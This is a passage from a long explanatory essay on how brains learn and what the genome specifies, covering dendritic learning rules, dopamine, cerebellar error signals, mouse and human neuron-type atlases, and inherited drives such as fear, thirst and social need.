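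This is good evidence that one neuron can use more than one rule. But neither rule by itself steers learning towards a goal, so the two rules don't explain how the mouse learned to press the lever. A teaching signal could still determine which synapses change by affecting when the neuron fires or which inputs are active together. Some selection seems to occur, because most strengthening happened early in training and in neurons that later became more involved in the movement.

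Other areas of the cortex also show differences between dendrites. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) trained mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, sounds produced larger responses in the outermost apical branches of neurons in the auditory cortex, but not in their basal dendrites. *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites* reports that in the whisker area of the cortex, the outermost branches of layer 5 neurons became more selective as mice learned to distinguish stimuli. Both studies measured responses, not the strength of individual synapses, so they are more direct evidence for different roles among dendrites than for different learning rules.

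### Dopamine and the striatum

The best evidence for three-factor learning comes from outside the cortex. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect juice. At first, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once a light or sound reliably predicted the juice, they fired at that cue instead. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dipped. This looks like a reward prediction error, a signal of how much better or worse things turned out than expected.

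Since 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues have disputed this interpretation. They propose that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times, and the dopamine response to it grew with experience. A simple prediction error should have stayed the same or shrunk as the mice came to expect some sugar. Other researchers have replied that prediction-error models can explain several of these results if they include a more realistic account of what the animal believes about its situation. The dispute is still open, but it is about what dopamine signals rather than whether it affects learning, and a three-factor rule could use either signal.

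Experiments on slices of mouse striatum, reviewed by Gerstner and colleagues, provide direct evidence of the eligibility trace that three-factor rules need. Researchers activated individual synapses together with the receiving neuron, then released dopamine after various delays. The receiving side of the synapse grew only if dopamine arrived about 0.3 to 2 seconds after the activation. *Remodelling of corticostriatal axonal boutons during motor learning* reports that learning a movement also strengthens synapses onto striatal neurons in living animals, but this alone doesn't show that dopamine selected those synapses by acting on a trace.

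### The cerebellum and the hippocampus

In the cerebellum, dedicated fibres carry the teaching signal. Purkinje cells, the main output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, each receive many thousands of weak inputs from granule-cell fibres and one very strong input from a climbing fibre. In the standard account, the climbing fibre fires when a movement goes wrong, which weakens the granule-cell synapses that were active shortly before. Each neuron that sends out climbing fibres supplies only a handful of Purkinje cells, so this signal is much more specific than the dopamine broadcast. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* argues that the signal can also vary in strength, which would let it convey the size of an error as well as its occurrence.

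Researchers disagree about which rule uses this signal. A newer proposal resembles the three-factor rule that uses random fluctuations. In this proposal, a climbing fibre sometimes fires spontaneously and slightly alters the movement. If a second climbing-fibre signal then reports an error, the granule-cell synapses that were active during the first signal weaken. If only one of the two signals occurs, the synapses strengthen or stay the same. *Climbing Fibers* notes that existing data on learning to control eye movements don't support this proposal.

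A climbing fibre delivers its signal directly to the neurons that learn from it, which are close to the cerebellum's output, so the brain doesn't have to pass errors back through many layers of adjustable synapses. The cerebellum therefore shows that inherited wiring can deliver fairly specific error signals, but it provides little evidence about how a deep hierarchy in the cortex could learn.

The hippocampus can learn from a single event. Its place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location. In mice running on a treadmill, a neuron can become a place cell after one plateau potential, a large electrical event in its dendrites that lasts a fraction of a second. Inputs active within several seconds before or after the plateau become stronger, and on the next lap the neuron fires near where the plateau occurred. Researchers can trigger this change by injecting current into the cell.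 Ordinary Hebbian learning usually requires many pairings in which the two neurons are active within tens of milliseconds of each other.

Even within a single hippocampal neuron, learning may differ between branches. The Transmitter's *Dendrites help neuroscientists see the forest for the trees* reports that calcium stored inside the cell shapes how synapses change on certain side branches of place cells. In *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, Mesa (2026) describes voltage recordings from hippocampal dendrites that also suggest a branch's role in learning depends on its distance from the cell body.

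### Do errors travel back through the cortex?

The mice that rotated the stripes didn't need to send errors through many stages, because the recorded neurons controlled the screen directly. Backpropagation is useful when neurons lack such direct control. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of backpropagation across the human visual system.

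The researchers used brain scans of eight people and magnetic recordings of four others, made while they looked at thousands of photographs. They gave the same photographs to artificial vision networks and calculated each layer's ordinary activity and the gradients that backpropagation would send to it. Then they tested how well a weighted sum of the activity, and separately of the gradients, could predict the brain's responses.

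The ordinary activity matched the brain in the expected order. Early layers best predicted early visual areas and early responses, while deeper layers predicted higher areas and later responses. Gradients also predicted brain activity, and adding them to the ordinary activity improved the predictions, mainly in higher visual areas and from 0.5 to 1.7 seconds after a picture appeared. But the gradients didn't match the brain in the order backpropagation would produce. In the main network studied, gradients from all layers matched best at about the same time instead of one after another from the top layer down. Gradients from deep layers also tended to match early visual areas, roughly the reverse of what backpropagation would produce, although this correlation was weak (−0.27).

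Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms, which seems too strong. The participants already knew how to see, so they may have had few errors to send back, and the gradients depend on training goals that the brain may not share. In several theories of cortical learning, errors also flow at the same time as ordinary signals, without a separate backward sweep. The study is better evidence against a literal copy of backpropagation than against a looser approximation. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that such approximations have long been available and that neuroscientists have been wrong to think the brain's biology rules them out. It may be right, but nobody has observed such a mechanism in the brain.

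Researchers have observed neuron-specific signals within one cortical area, and learning rules that differ between parts of the brain and even between parts of a single neuron. Nobody has followed an error from one cortical area back through several others and shown that it changed synapses in the right direction at each stage. The whole cortex might learn by an accurate approximation of backpropagation, or each area might receive its own rough teaching signal and learn mostly from local regularities.

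### How much genome would several rules need?

A set of rules for different regions and dendrites takes more inherited information than one universal rule, but probably not much more. If each rule has 20 settings, such as how quickly a trace fades, how strongly dopamine affects it and how large each change is, and each setting takes 8 bits, then a rule would take 160 bits, or 20 bytes. Fifty cell types with a separate rule for each of three places on the neuron would take 24,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes. A thousand different rules would take 20 kilobytes.

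The molecules that carry out the rules take more information to specify. A synapse contains over a thousand kinds of protein. If a typical one has 500 amino acids, its gene needs 1,500 bases, or at most 3,000 bits, so a thousand of them would take up to 375 kilobytes. But cells can use the same proteins for many rules, in different amounts and places. The first rule therefore requires most of the information, and adding another may require little more than some regulatory DNA that makes one cell type produce more of a receptor or less of an enzyme.

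Researchers may also observe more rules than the genome specifies. When a pyramidal neuron fires, the signal spreads easily into its basal dendrites but may reach distant apical branches only weakly. Suppose every synapse follows the same molecular rule and strengthens if it is active while the calcium around it is high. The neuron's own firing would usually supply that calcium on a basal dendrite, but on a distant apical branch it would have to come from neighbouring synapses that were active at the same time. This single rule could produce both patterns that Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama found. The difference would come from the neuron's shape and electrical properties, which the genome has to specify anyway.

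## Where are the brain's neuron types concentrated?

The compact wiring rules discussed so far refer to types of neuron, not individual neurons, and the estimate for an error circuit in the cortex assumed 50 types. Atlases from 2023 list about 5,000 types in the whole mouse brain. Most of these are in the brainstem and hypothalamus, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) take this as a sign that the genome specifies the deep regions piece by piece, while the cortex and cerebellum mostly repeat a few designs.

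### How researchers sort and place neurons

The RNA in a cell shows which of its genes are active. In single-cell RNA sequencing, researchers break up a piece of tissue, capture each cell in its own droplet and label all the RNA in that droplet with a DNA tag specific to it. They then read the RNA of many cells together and use the tags to tell which cell each piece came from. This gives them a table of RNA counts with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. A program groups cells with similar rows and keeps splitting the groups until the parts no longer differ in enough genes. Researchers call the final groups clusters and treat them as candidate cell types. Large neurons often break while being isolated, so some teams sequence only the RNA in the nucleus, which survives better.

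Breaking up the tissue destroys the information about where each cell was. *Brain Spatial Genomics Atlases* describes MERFISH, an imaging method that keeps this information by working on intact slices of brain. MERFISH assigns each gene a barcode, such as bright, dark, dark, bright. Over several rounds of imaging, fluorescent probes make an RNA molecule light up or stay dark according to its gene's barcode, so a microscope can identify hundreds of genes in one slice. For an atlas released in 2006, the Allen Institute needed a separate experiment for each of more than 20,000 genes.

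Slide-seq, another method, captures RNA from a slice on tiny beads whose positions are known. A bead can pick up RNA from more than one cell, so a program has to estimate which cell types the RNA came from.

### Thousands of types in the mouse brain

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sequenced about 7 million cells from 317 mice and kept the 4 million with good enough RNA. They sorted these cells at four levels, into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. Neurons make up 5,205 of the clusters, most of them in six large groups:

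| Neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory: cortex, hippocampus and related areas | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory: the same areas, plus striatum and its neighbours | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory: thalamus and a small structure above it | 10 | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine: midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory: midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

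Some neurons at the front of the hypothalamus resemble those near the striatum and appear in two rows. Even so, the last two rows contain almost half of all neuronal clusters. Sampling can't explain this, because Yao and colleagues sequenced far more cells from the cortex than from any deep region. They probably also missed some types in the midbrain and hindbrain, because large neurons there are especially fragile.

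Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, reached a similar total with a different method. They sequenced 4.4 million nuclei from 92 places in the brain and found 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. They estimated that this was about 90% of the types their method could detect. They then used Slide-seq to map 1,937 of the clusters to locations in the brain. The midbrain had the greatest diversity, followed by the hypothalamus and the lower parts of the brainstem, the pons and medulla.

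In *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) used MERFISH to image about 10 million cells. Their data show how closely neuron types are mixed, but don't provide an independent count of types, because they matched the cells to Yao and colleagues' clusters. For each cell, they counted the neuronal subclasses among its 50 nearest neighbours. This number was substantially higher in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus than elsewhere, so different subclasses are intermingled in those regions, not just separated into small, uniform areas.

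However, Yao and colleagues found more clusters in individual cortical areas than in many individual nuclei (compact groups of neurons) of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The deep regions probably have high totals because each nucleus adds types of its own, while neighbouring cortical areas contain largely the same ones. According to The Scientist's *A Cell by Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain*, Hongkui Zeng, who worked on the atlas, had assumed that other regions would resemble the cortex.

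### Humans and other primates

The human atlas covers more than 3 million nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three donors. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. The human clusters are a coarser division than the mouse ones, and the researchers used different methods, so these totals don't show that humans have fewer types than mice.

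The pattern across regions is much the same as in mice. One very mixed group, which includes most neurons of the hypothalamus and many in the midbrain and hindbrain, contains about a third of the human subclusters but only 9% of the sampled cells. One group of excitatory neurons from the upper layers of the cortex has over four times as many cells but fewer than 250 subclusters. Kimberly Siletti, a co-author of the human study, said in Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) that the result surprised the team and probably reflects how complex the brainstem's circuits are.

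There is less evidence from other primates. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* covers 18 regions of this small monkey's brain, but only small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem, so it is a poor test of whether those regions have the most neuron types.

### Repeating a design or adding new ones

The deep regions of the brain turned out to have more diverse neuron types than the cortex, where neuroscientists had good reason to expect the greatest diversity. The retina has dozens of neuron types in stereotyped circuits, and many of them perform their own computation. Richard Masland, who studied the retina, estimated in 2004 that the cortex might have as many as 1,000 types. Chen and Macosko, who had worked on the atlas of Langlieb and colleagues, explain the greater diversity of the deep regions using Byrnes's division of the brain into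 a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. They place the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum in the learning subsystem, and the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a group of structures next to the striatum) in the steering subsystem.

They describe the relation between neurons and types as a power law:

T = c Nᵃ

where T is the number of types in a region, N is the number of neurons, and c is a constant. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope a. Chen and Macosko report a slope below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem, but they don't state the values. To see what such slopes mean, suppose that a is 0.2. A region with ten times as many neurons would then have only 1.6 times as many types. With a slope of 1.2, it would have 16 times as many.

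Chen and Macosko base their explanation of the learning subsystem on the idea of a common circuit whose function depends on its input. If the same kinds of neuron can learn about faces or music, evolution can enlarge the subsystem by adding more of those neurons. Like Byrnes, they treat the differences between cortical areas as hyperparameters.

Chen and Macosko argue that additional circuits in the steering subsystem mostly handle additional problems. To swallow, an animal has to contract dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with its breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. Learning this by trial and error would be dangerous. They compare such circuits to the code in tax software, where each special case needs its own instructions. They conclude that evolution has added a specialised set of neurons for each of many such problems, including producing the drives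 that signal to the learning subsystem what matters.

Some of Yao and colleagues' data support a link between these types and inherited behaviour. They found 26 clusters of cells that came mostly or entirely from one sex, mainly in the hypothalamus, the hindbrain, the pallidum and part of the amygdala. This is roughly where one would expect them if males and females had evolved separate circuits for reproductive behaviour.

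The power law is less convincing. The slope would be 0 if a region consisted only of identical modules, because adding modules would add no types, and 1 if every module had its own types, because the number of types would grow in proportion to the number of neurons. A slope above 1 means that larger regions have fewer neurons per type, which doesn't follow from the argument about special cases. The slope also depends on where anatomists draw the boundaries between regions. The large difference between the two subsystems seems to be safer evidence than a slope above 1.

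Comparing regions of the mouse brain also can't show how the number of neuron types in a region changes as the region grows over evolutionary time. To find that out, researchers would need to count types in the same regions of many species with the same method. Chen and Macosko say that the learning subsystems have kept similar numbers of types through evolution, which would fit their account.

### What wiring rules for 5,000 types would take

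If the genome had to encode, for every ordered pair of neuron types, whether the first connects to the second, 5,000 types would require 5,000² = 25 million bits, or about 3 megabytes. That is most of the brain's share of the genome, which is 4 megabytes under one set of plausible assumptions.

Such a table would be wasteful if each type connected to only a few others. If every type had 50 targets, the genome could list them instead. It takes log₂(5,000), or about 12.3 bits, to name one of 5,000 types, so the whole list would take

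5,000 × 50 × 12.3 ≈ 3.1 million bits

or about 0.4 megabytes. The order of the targets doesn't matter, and a code that took advantage of this would need only about 0.25 megabytes.

Even a full table for a cortex with 100 types would need only 100² = 10,000 bits, or just over 1 kilobyte. On these assumptions, the list for the whole brain is about 300 times as large, and most of it covers connections to and from types in the deep regions. These figures leave out the strengths of the connections, their positions on the receiving neurons and the guidance of growing fibres. The number of targets is only an illustration.

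### How much depends on where researchers draw the line?

Yao and colleagues kept two clusters separate only if at least eight genes clearly distinguished them, while Langlieb and colleagues required three. Neither number comes from a theory of what a cell type is. Yao and colleagues also roughly halved the score they required for a few very mixed groups of hindbrain neurons and for some non-neuronal cells. Sorting these groups again added 91 clusters, less than 2% of the total, so any inflation of the count in the hindbrain, one of the regions with the most types, was small.

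A more serious problem is that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ from one another in fewer genes than clusters in the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum do. A stricter standard for separating types would therefore merge more of them in the first three regions. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and Macosko's description of most of these types as highly discrete. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true cell types. When they tested how reliably a program could assign cells to their groups, its median accuracy was 87% for clusters and 98% for subclasses.

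The concentration in the deep regions survives at the coarser level, though. The two midbrain and hindbrain groups have almost five times as many clusters as the excitatory neurons of the cortex and hippocampus, and they still have about four times as many subclasses. The choice of level makes a much bigger difference to the size of the wiring table:

| Level in the atlas of Yao and colleagues | Groups | One bit per ordered pair |
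|---|---|---|
| Classes | 34 | 145 bytes |
| Subclasses | 338 | 14 kilobytes |
| Supertypes | 1,201 | 180 kilobytes |
| Clusters | 5,322 | 3.5 megabytes |

Nobody knows which of these levels, if any, matches the units that developing neurons use when they form connections. Two clusters might differ in a few genes and still connect to the same targets. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) combines gene expression with the shapes and electrical behaviour of mouse neurons, but it doesn't list which types connect to each other.

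### Gradients that a count of types misses

Counting neuron types in the cortex could understate how much inherited detail it contains, even if the count is low. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) sequenced nuclei from eight areas of human cortex and found that the areas shared many types, but the proportions of these types and the activity of their genes changed systematically from the front of the cortex to the back. The clearest exception to this sharing was the primary visual cortex, which had some excitatory types of its own in the layer that receives visual input.

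A gradual change across areas doesn't add neuron types, but it can still change how each area works. Suppose the genome set ten properties of each of 100 types separately in each of 200 cortical areas, with 8 bits for each setting. That would take 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes, half the size of the list of targets for the whole brain. If each property of each type instead followed a smooth gradient described by three numbers, the total would be only 3 kilobytes. Jorstad and colleagues' finding suggests that much of the variation is closer to a smooth gradient, but the number of types would be the same in both cases, so counting them can't show which is right.

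NOMIS Foundation's *Scientists complete first drafts of developing mammalian brain cell atlases* reports that each region of the cortex has a characteristic combination of neuron types, and that sensory experience such as vision is strongly linked to how regions specialise. Some of the differences between areas in an adult atlas may therefore result from learning or activity rather than inheritance.

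### Are the deep regions diverse because they are old?

The hypothalamus and brainstem might have many neuron types simply because they have had a long time to accumulate them. Yao and colleagues suggest that these regions are older and serve survival functions such as feeding and reproduction. In their view, many dedicated circuits there have changed little during evolution, while the cortex and other upper regions have expanded and diversified faster.

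Chen and Macosko dispute the claim about age. They point out that the ancestor of all vertebrates already had a forerunner of the cortex alongside its hypothalamus, and that even fruit flies have a separate learning centre. They also think the midbrain has continued to gain new types in recent evolution, contrary to the idea that its types have barely changed. Age alone also doesn't easily explain the thalamus, which is old and deep but has only about 150 excitatory clusters. Function seems to explain the differences better. Both teams expect to find many dedicated circuits in regions that control breathing, temperature, feeding and reproduction.

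### Thousands of types from the same genes

Even a reliable count of types would not measure how much DNA they require. Langlieb and colleagues needed a median of three genes to distinguish a type from all the others, and different combinations of the same genes can distinguish different types. Forty genes, taken three at a time, give 9,880 combinations, more than the number of types in either mouse atlas.

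Transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down, seem to provide many of these combinations. Yao and colleagues identified a cell's subclass with 94% accuracy from 534 transcription factor genes, compared with 98% from all 8,460 genes that helped distinguish the clusters. They also found groups of transcription factors that tend to be active together. One group is specific to inhibitory neurons in the midbrain and pons, but biologists know it best for controlling the development of blood. Evolution evidently reused an existing set of genes for those neurons.

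A new type could therefore require only some regulatory DNA that turns on a different combination of genes. It might require even less if position in the embryo and time of birth affected a neuron independently, since 20 instructions, for ten positions and ten times, could then produce 100 types. Some clusters may mostly reflect where their cells formed. In the medulla, for example, neurons still differ in the activity of Hox genes, which mark position from head to tail in an embryo.

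Wiring rules could be shortened in the same way. Yao and colleagues sorted their transcription factors into 52 groups. Suppose connections depended only on which of these groups were active in the two neurons, as in the model of Barabási and colleagues. Listing the active groups in every cluster would take 52 × 5,322, or about 277,000 bits. Storing a 4-bit connection strength for every ordered pair of groups would add about 11,000 bits. The total would be roughly 36 kilobytes, less than a tenth of the list that names 50 targets for each type.

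That saving is possible only if the connections follow general rules. If swallowing, thirst and the control of breathing each need exceptions to those rules, the genome has to specify them separately, and the longer list is more accurate. Chen and Macosko's comparison with tax software implies there are many such exceptions. Gene activity alone can't show whether they are right, because that depends on how well a neuron's connections can be predicted from the genes it shares with other types.

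## How could inherited drives and rewards steer what is learned?

Chen and Macosko think many neuron types in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce drives. It is fairly easy to see how inherited wiring could produce thirst. Some neurons sense how concentrated the body's fluids are, and the genome can connect them to others that make the animal look for water. Feelings about spiders and friends are harder to explain. Many people get nervous when someone merely mentions a spider, and most people care what their friends think of them. If the cortex learns from scratch, the neurons that come to represent "spider" or "friend" differ from one person to the next, so the genome can't contain instructions for connecting those particular neurons to fear or affection.

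Marblestone illustrates this puzzle in an essay for Asterisk with the shame he feels if he makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The circuits that produce shame have no inherited concept of a scientist. He considers this a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how abstract symbols connect to what they stand for. The inherited map of the cortex helps only a little, because the genome could send fibres from a drive circuit to the region that usually comes to process faces, but it couldn't pick out the neurons there that respond to a particular friend.

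### Many cost functions instead of one

Machine learning researchers often train a network with one simple loss function, such as the error in predicting the next word. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) proposes that brains use many loss functions, which differ between areas and change as the animal grows up. On this view, evolution shaped these functions so that each species learns what it needs.

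They argue that a young animal seldom finds out what the right answer was. It gets plenty of unlabelled sights and sounds, but an algorithm that only looks for common patterns in them could miss rare but important ones. A more specific cost function could direct learning towards those. Like Patel, they think the genome could specify such a function with little information.

A duckling memorises what its parent looks like, then uses that memory as a target to follow, which helps it learn other skills such as foraging. Indigo buntings memorise the constellations before they leave the nest and later use them to navigate, and hormones reverse their direction of flight between seasons. The genome has to specify what kind of thing to memorise, when to do so and what to use the memory for, but it doesn't have to contain a picture of the parent or a star map.

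### Learning to see hands

Ullman, Harari and Dorfman's *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012) shows how simple an inherited bias could be. Their computer model learned to find hands in video without labelled examples. It started with a detector for "mover" events, in which one moving thing makes another move, as when a hand pushes a cup. The detector only needs to compare the directions of motion in neighbouring parts of the image. Because hands cause many of these events, the detector supplied the model with many images that were likely to show hands.

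From these pictures, the model learned to recognise hands by appearance instead of motion. It also learned where hands tend to be relative to the rest of the body. Each kind of cue provided new examples for learning the others. Finally, the model used the positions of hands to learn how a face looks when the person is looking in a given direction, on the assumption that people tend to look towards hands. For a child, judging gaze is a step towards paying attention to the same things as an adult, and so towards imitation.

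A learner can become better than the crude detector that trains it. Suppose the motion cue picks out 1,000 patches of video, of which 600 show hands and 400 show other things, such as balls and doors. The hands resemble one another more than the other things do, so a program that learns what many of the patches have in common will mostly learn about hands. It can then reject the balls and doors that the motion cue let through. As Marblestone and colleagues point out, the frog's retina contains a circuit that works as a kind of bug detector, so genes can probably specify a motion detector of about this complexity.

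It is less clear whether babies use such a detector. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* describes an experiment in which children aged 3 to 30 months watched videos of other children playing. They looked at hands more when the hands were doing something complex, and the effect increased with age. *Protracted development of gaze behaviour*, a study of thousands of people aged 5 to 72, found that attention to faces and to objects someone is touching continues to develop into adolescence. These results are consistent with a simple cue starting a long process of learning, but also with children learning about hands without such a cue.

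### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Ullman's detector could help a brain learn what a hand is, but it wouldn't give anyone feelings about hands. Byrnes has proposed a mechanism for that second step, which he sets out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* and which Marblestone explained to Patel. With a spider, it would work as follows:

1. Something small and dark skitters towards a person. A circuit in the brainstem responds to its size, contrast and motion, and triggers a flinch. The flinch also counts as a negative reward. The circuit is crude, so it may react to a centipede and miss a spider that is sitting still.
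2. The same circuit turns the person's eyes and attention towards the spider. For that moment, activity in the cortex is mostly about the spider.
3. Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from many cortical neurons and learns to predict the flinch. Inputs that were active just before the flinch grow stronger. Byrnes calls a predictor of this kind a thought assessor.
4. Later, someone says that there is a spider on the person's back. The word activates some of the same cortical neurons as the sight of a spider, so the thought assessor predicts a flinch, even though the brainstem has detected nothing.
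5. This prediction reaches the steering subsystem, which responds with a milder version of the original reaction and a lower reward. Plans that involve spiders now seem bad before any spider appears, and the person learns to avoid them.

The genome would have to specify the detector, the flinch and a place where signals about the flinch meet signals from the cortex, but not which neurons represent spiders. Byrnes thinks there are hundreds or thousands of thought assessors, each trained to predict a different signal from the steering subsystem, such as crying, goosebumps or the taste of salt.

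In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*, Byrnes explains that this is supervised learning, because the correct answer arrives a fraction of a second after the prediction. Supervised learning can be faster than learning from rewards, which show only how good the outcome was, and it avoids the hardest part of credit assignment. A thought assessor can consist of a single layer of adjustable synapses next to the signal it predicts, so a three-factor rule is enough.

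A critic objected that the person in this example should become afraid of everything else that was active in the cortex at the time. If a spider lands on an exercise bike in a dark basement, why doesn't the person become afraid of exercise bikes? Byrnes replied that the person does learn to be slightly afraid of them, but too slightly to notice. A simple version of the predictor shows how this could work. Let xᵢ be the activity of input i and wᵢ the strength of its synapse. The prediction is

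p = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

and afterwards each synapse changes by

Δwᵢ = η (s − p) xᵢ

where s is 1 if a flinch followed and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that η is 0.2, that all the weights start at 0, and that one input each stands for the spider, the bike and the basement. The first spider raises all three weights equally. The person then sees five more spiders in other places, followed by five exercise bikes without spiders, also in other places:

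| | Spider | Bike | Basement |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the spider on the bike | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After five more spiders | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After five bikes without spiders | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

If the word "spider" activates the spider input at half strength, the prediction is 0.37, five times the prediction for a bike. The predictor can learn which input matters without anyone specifying it.

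But most conversations about spiders end without one appearing, so under this rule they should weaken the prediction, as the uneventful bikes did. Byrnes answers that the steering subsystem often treats the predictor's output as correct when it has no evidence of its own, so the error is zero and no synapse changes. But then the uneventful bikes shouldn't change anything either. The theory therefore needs an inherited rule for when the absence of a spider counts as evidence of safety. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem can raise or lower the predictor's learning rate, and it could apply such a rule that way.

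### Friends and jokes

Laughter would work in much the same way, according to Marblestone in Asterisk. An inherited circuit makes a baby laugh when there are mild signs of danger but no serious threat, as in tickling or peekaboo. A thought assessor learns to predict the laugh from what the cortex is representing. The things that seem funny become more abstract as the child's concepts do. Marblestone says experiments with tickled rats have found the inherited circuit.

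Sympathy with a friend requires additional mechanisms, because a brain has to distinguish its own feelings from the friend's. Byrnes proposes that one set of thought assessors learns to recognize cortical activity that represents pleasure or distress, and that it learns only while people are paying attention to their own bodies. When they notice another person, an innate reflex briefly turns their attention away from their bodies. The cortical neurons that represent feelings are then free to respond to the other person. If a friend smiles, these neurons represent pleasure, because the observer has learned to associate smiling with pleasure. The thought assessors signal this to the steering subsystem, which can treat it as the friend's pleasure because the reflex has just occurred.

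Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the control of attention, and much less confident about his accounts of particular social instincts, which he calls oversimplified at best. That ranking seems right. His account of sympathy depends on shifts of attention that last a fraction of a second, each coordinated with a change in learning rate, and there is little direct evidence for this combination.

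### Circuits for thirst, mating and company

The evidence that inherited drive circuits exist is much stronger. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) note that separate groups of neurons in and around the hypothalamus control hunger, fullness, thirst and sleep. In their own experiments, in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, they found similar neurons for social need.

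The researchers kept adult female mice alone for up to five days, then returned them to their sisters. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sister afterwards, though an hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days. In one small part of the hypothalamus, some neurons were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when its sister came back. Others did the reverse. When the researchers used light to activate the "isolation" neurons, mice that already had company sought more of it. They also avoided the place where this happened, which suggests the activity was unpleasant. Activating the "reunion" neurons made isolated mice seek less company, and mice preferred the place where that happened.

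Most neurons in each group matched a single cell type in an atlas of the region, as expected if Chen and Macosko are right about dedicated circuits. The drive's strength also differed among six strains of mice, so genes probably affect it.

Liu and colleagues found that mice detect company mainly by touch. Sisters separated by a perforated divider could hear and smell each other, but they still sought extra contact afterwards. Blind mice responded like sighted ones. Running through a cloth-lined tunnel 30 times reduced the mice's need for company, while an unlined tunnel had no effect. Soft cloth also inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons. The genome therefore doesn't need to specify what a sister is, because gentle touch can serve as a rough substitute, much as a skittering motion does in Byrnes's spider detector.

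Touch may not be the whole explanation, because the reunion neurons responded more to a returning sister than to an unfamiliar female, a pup or a castrated male. The sister may have touched the mouse differently, or the mouse may have recognised her. The isolation neurons receive input from parts of the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala, so learned information could reach them, but the experiments didn't test whether it does.

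When sister mice reunited, dopamine also increased in part of the striatum, which could allow this drive to affect learning. The team measured this in only three mice of the main strain, but found the same increase in a second strain.

Drives also affect one another. The isolation neurons connect to others that suppress appetite, and isolated mice lost weight. Marblestone's essay mentions a different hypothalamic circuit that combines an animal's drive state with social contact to control mating. *Balancing acts* (Korotkova, 2026) describes intermingled groups of neurons in another part of the hypothalamus that influence feeding, anxiety and social behaviour. An animal's reward function is therefore unlikely to be a simple sum of points for food, water and company, because the value of each depends on the others.

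Even so, the specification of drives and rewards might be fairly short. Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that a few thousand lines of pseudocode could describe the human hypothalamus reasonably well. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain implies about 25 bytes per line, so 4,000 lines would take 100 kilobytes. That is a quarter of the size of the list that names 50 targets for each of 5,000 neuron types. This figure leaves out the brainstem and the instructions for growing circuits that do what the pseudocode describes.

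### Detectors for threats and faces

The steering subsystem can't rely on the visual cortex to find spiders or faces, because the visual cortex has to learn to see. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain has a second visual system in the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain. In mice, the superior colliculus is important for processing visual threats quickly. Burnett (2023) studied mutant mice that detected threats quickly but took longer than their siblings to start escaping. Visual responses in their superior colliculus were normal, so the delay must arise between detecting a threat and acting on it. Detection and reaction thus seem partly separate, as in Byrnes's theory.

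Innate circuits can also control fairly elaborate behaviour without the cortex. Byrnes cites a 1982 study in which rats that had lost their cortex in infancy appeared to suckle normally. Another critic doubted that simple reflexes could explain how newborn opossums, after less than two weeks in the womb, climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat. Byrnes suggested a newborn might only need to move towards a stronger smell and turn at random when something blocks its way.

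An inherited face detector could be just as simple. Marblestone and colleagues suggest a rule that detects two dark dots above a horizontal line. Very young babies prefer dots arranged like a face to the same dots upside down. One study reported this preference in third-trimester fetuses, but others have questioned its methods. Researchers still disagree about whether the preference is innate. Over roughly the first year, babies come to prefer real faces to face-like patterns, as we would expect if a crude detector guided learning.

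The monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues raised without seeing faces later looked at hands more than at faces, which is hard to reconcile with this idea. If macaques are born with a face detector, its influence must be weak or fade without use. Byrnes also isn't certain that the detectors are in the superior colliculus, and he criticises the methods of some studies that place them there. A face detector also can't be the only basis of human social feelings, because, as Byrnes points out, blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. Sounds, touch or other cues must be enough to produce them.

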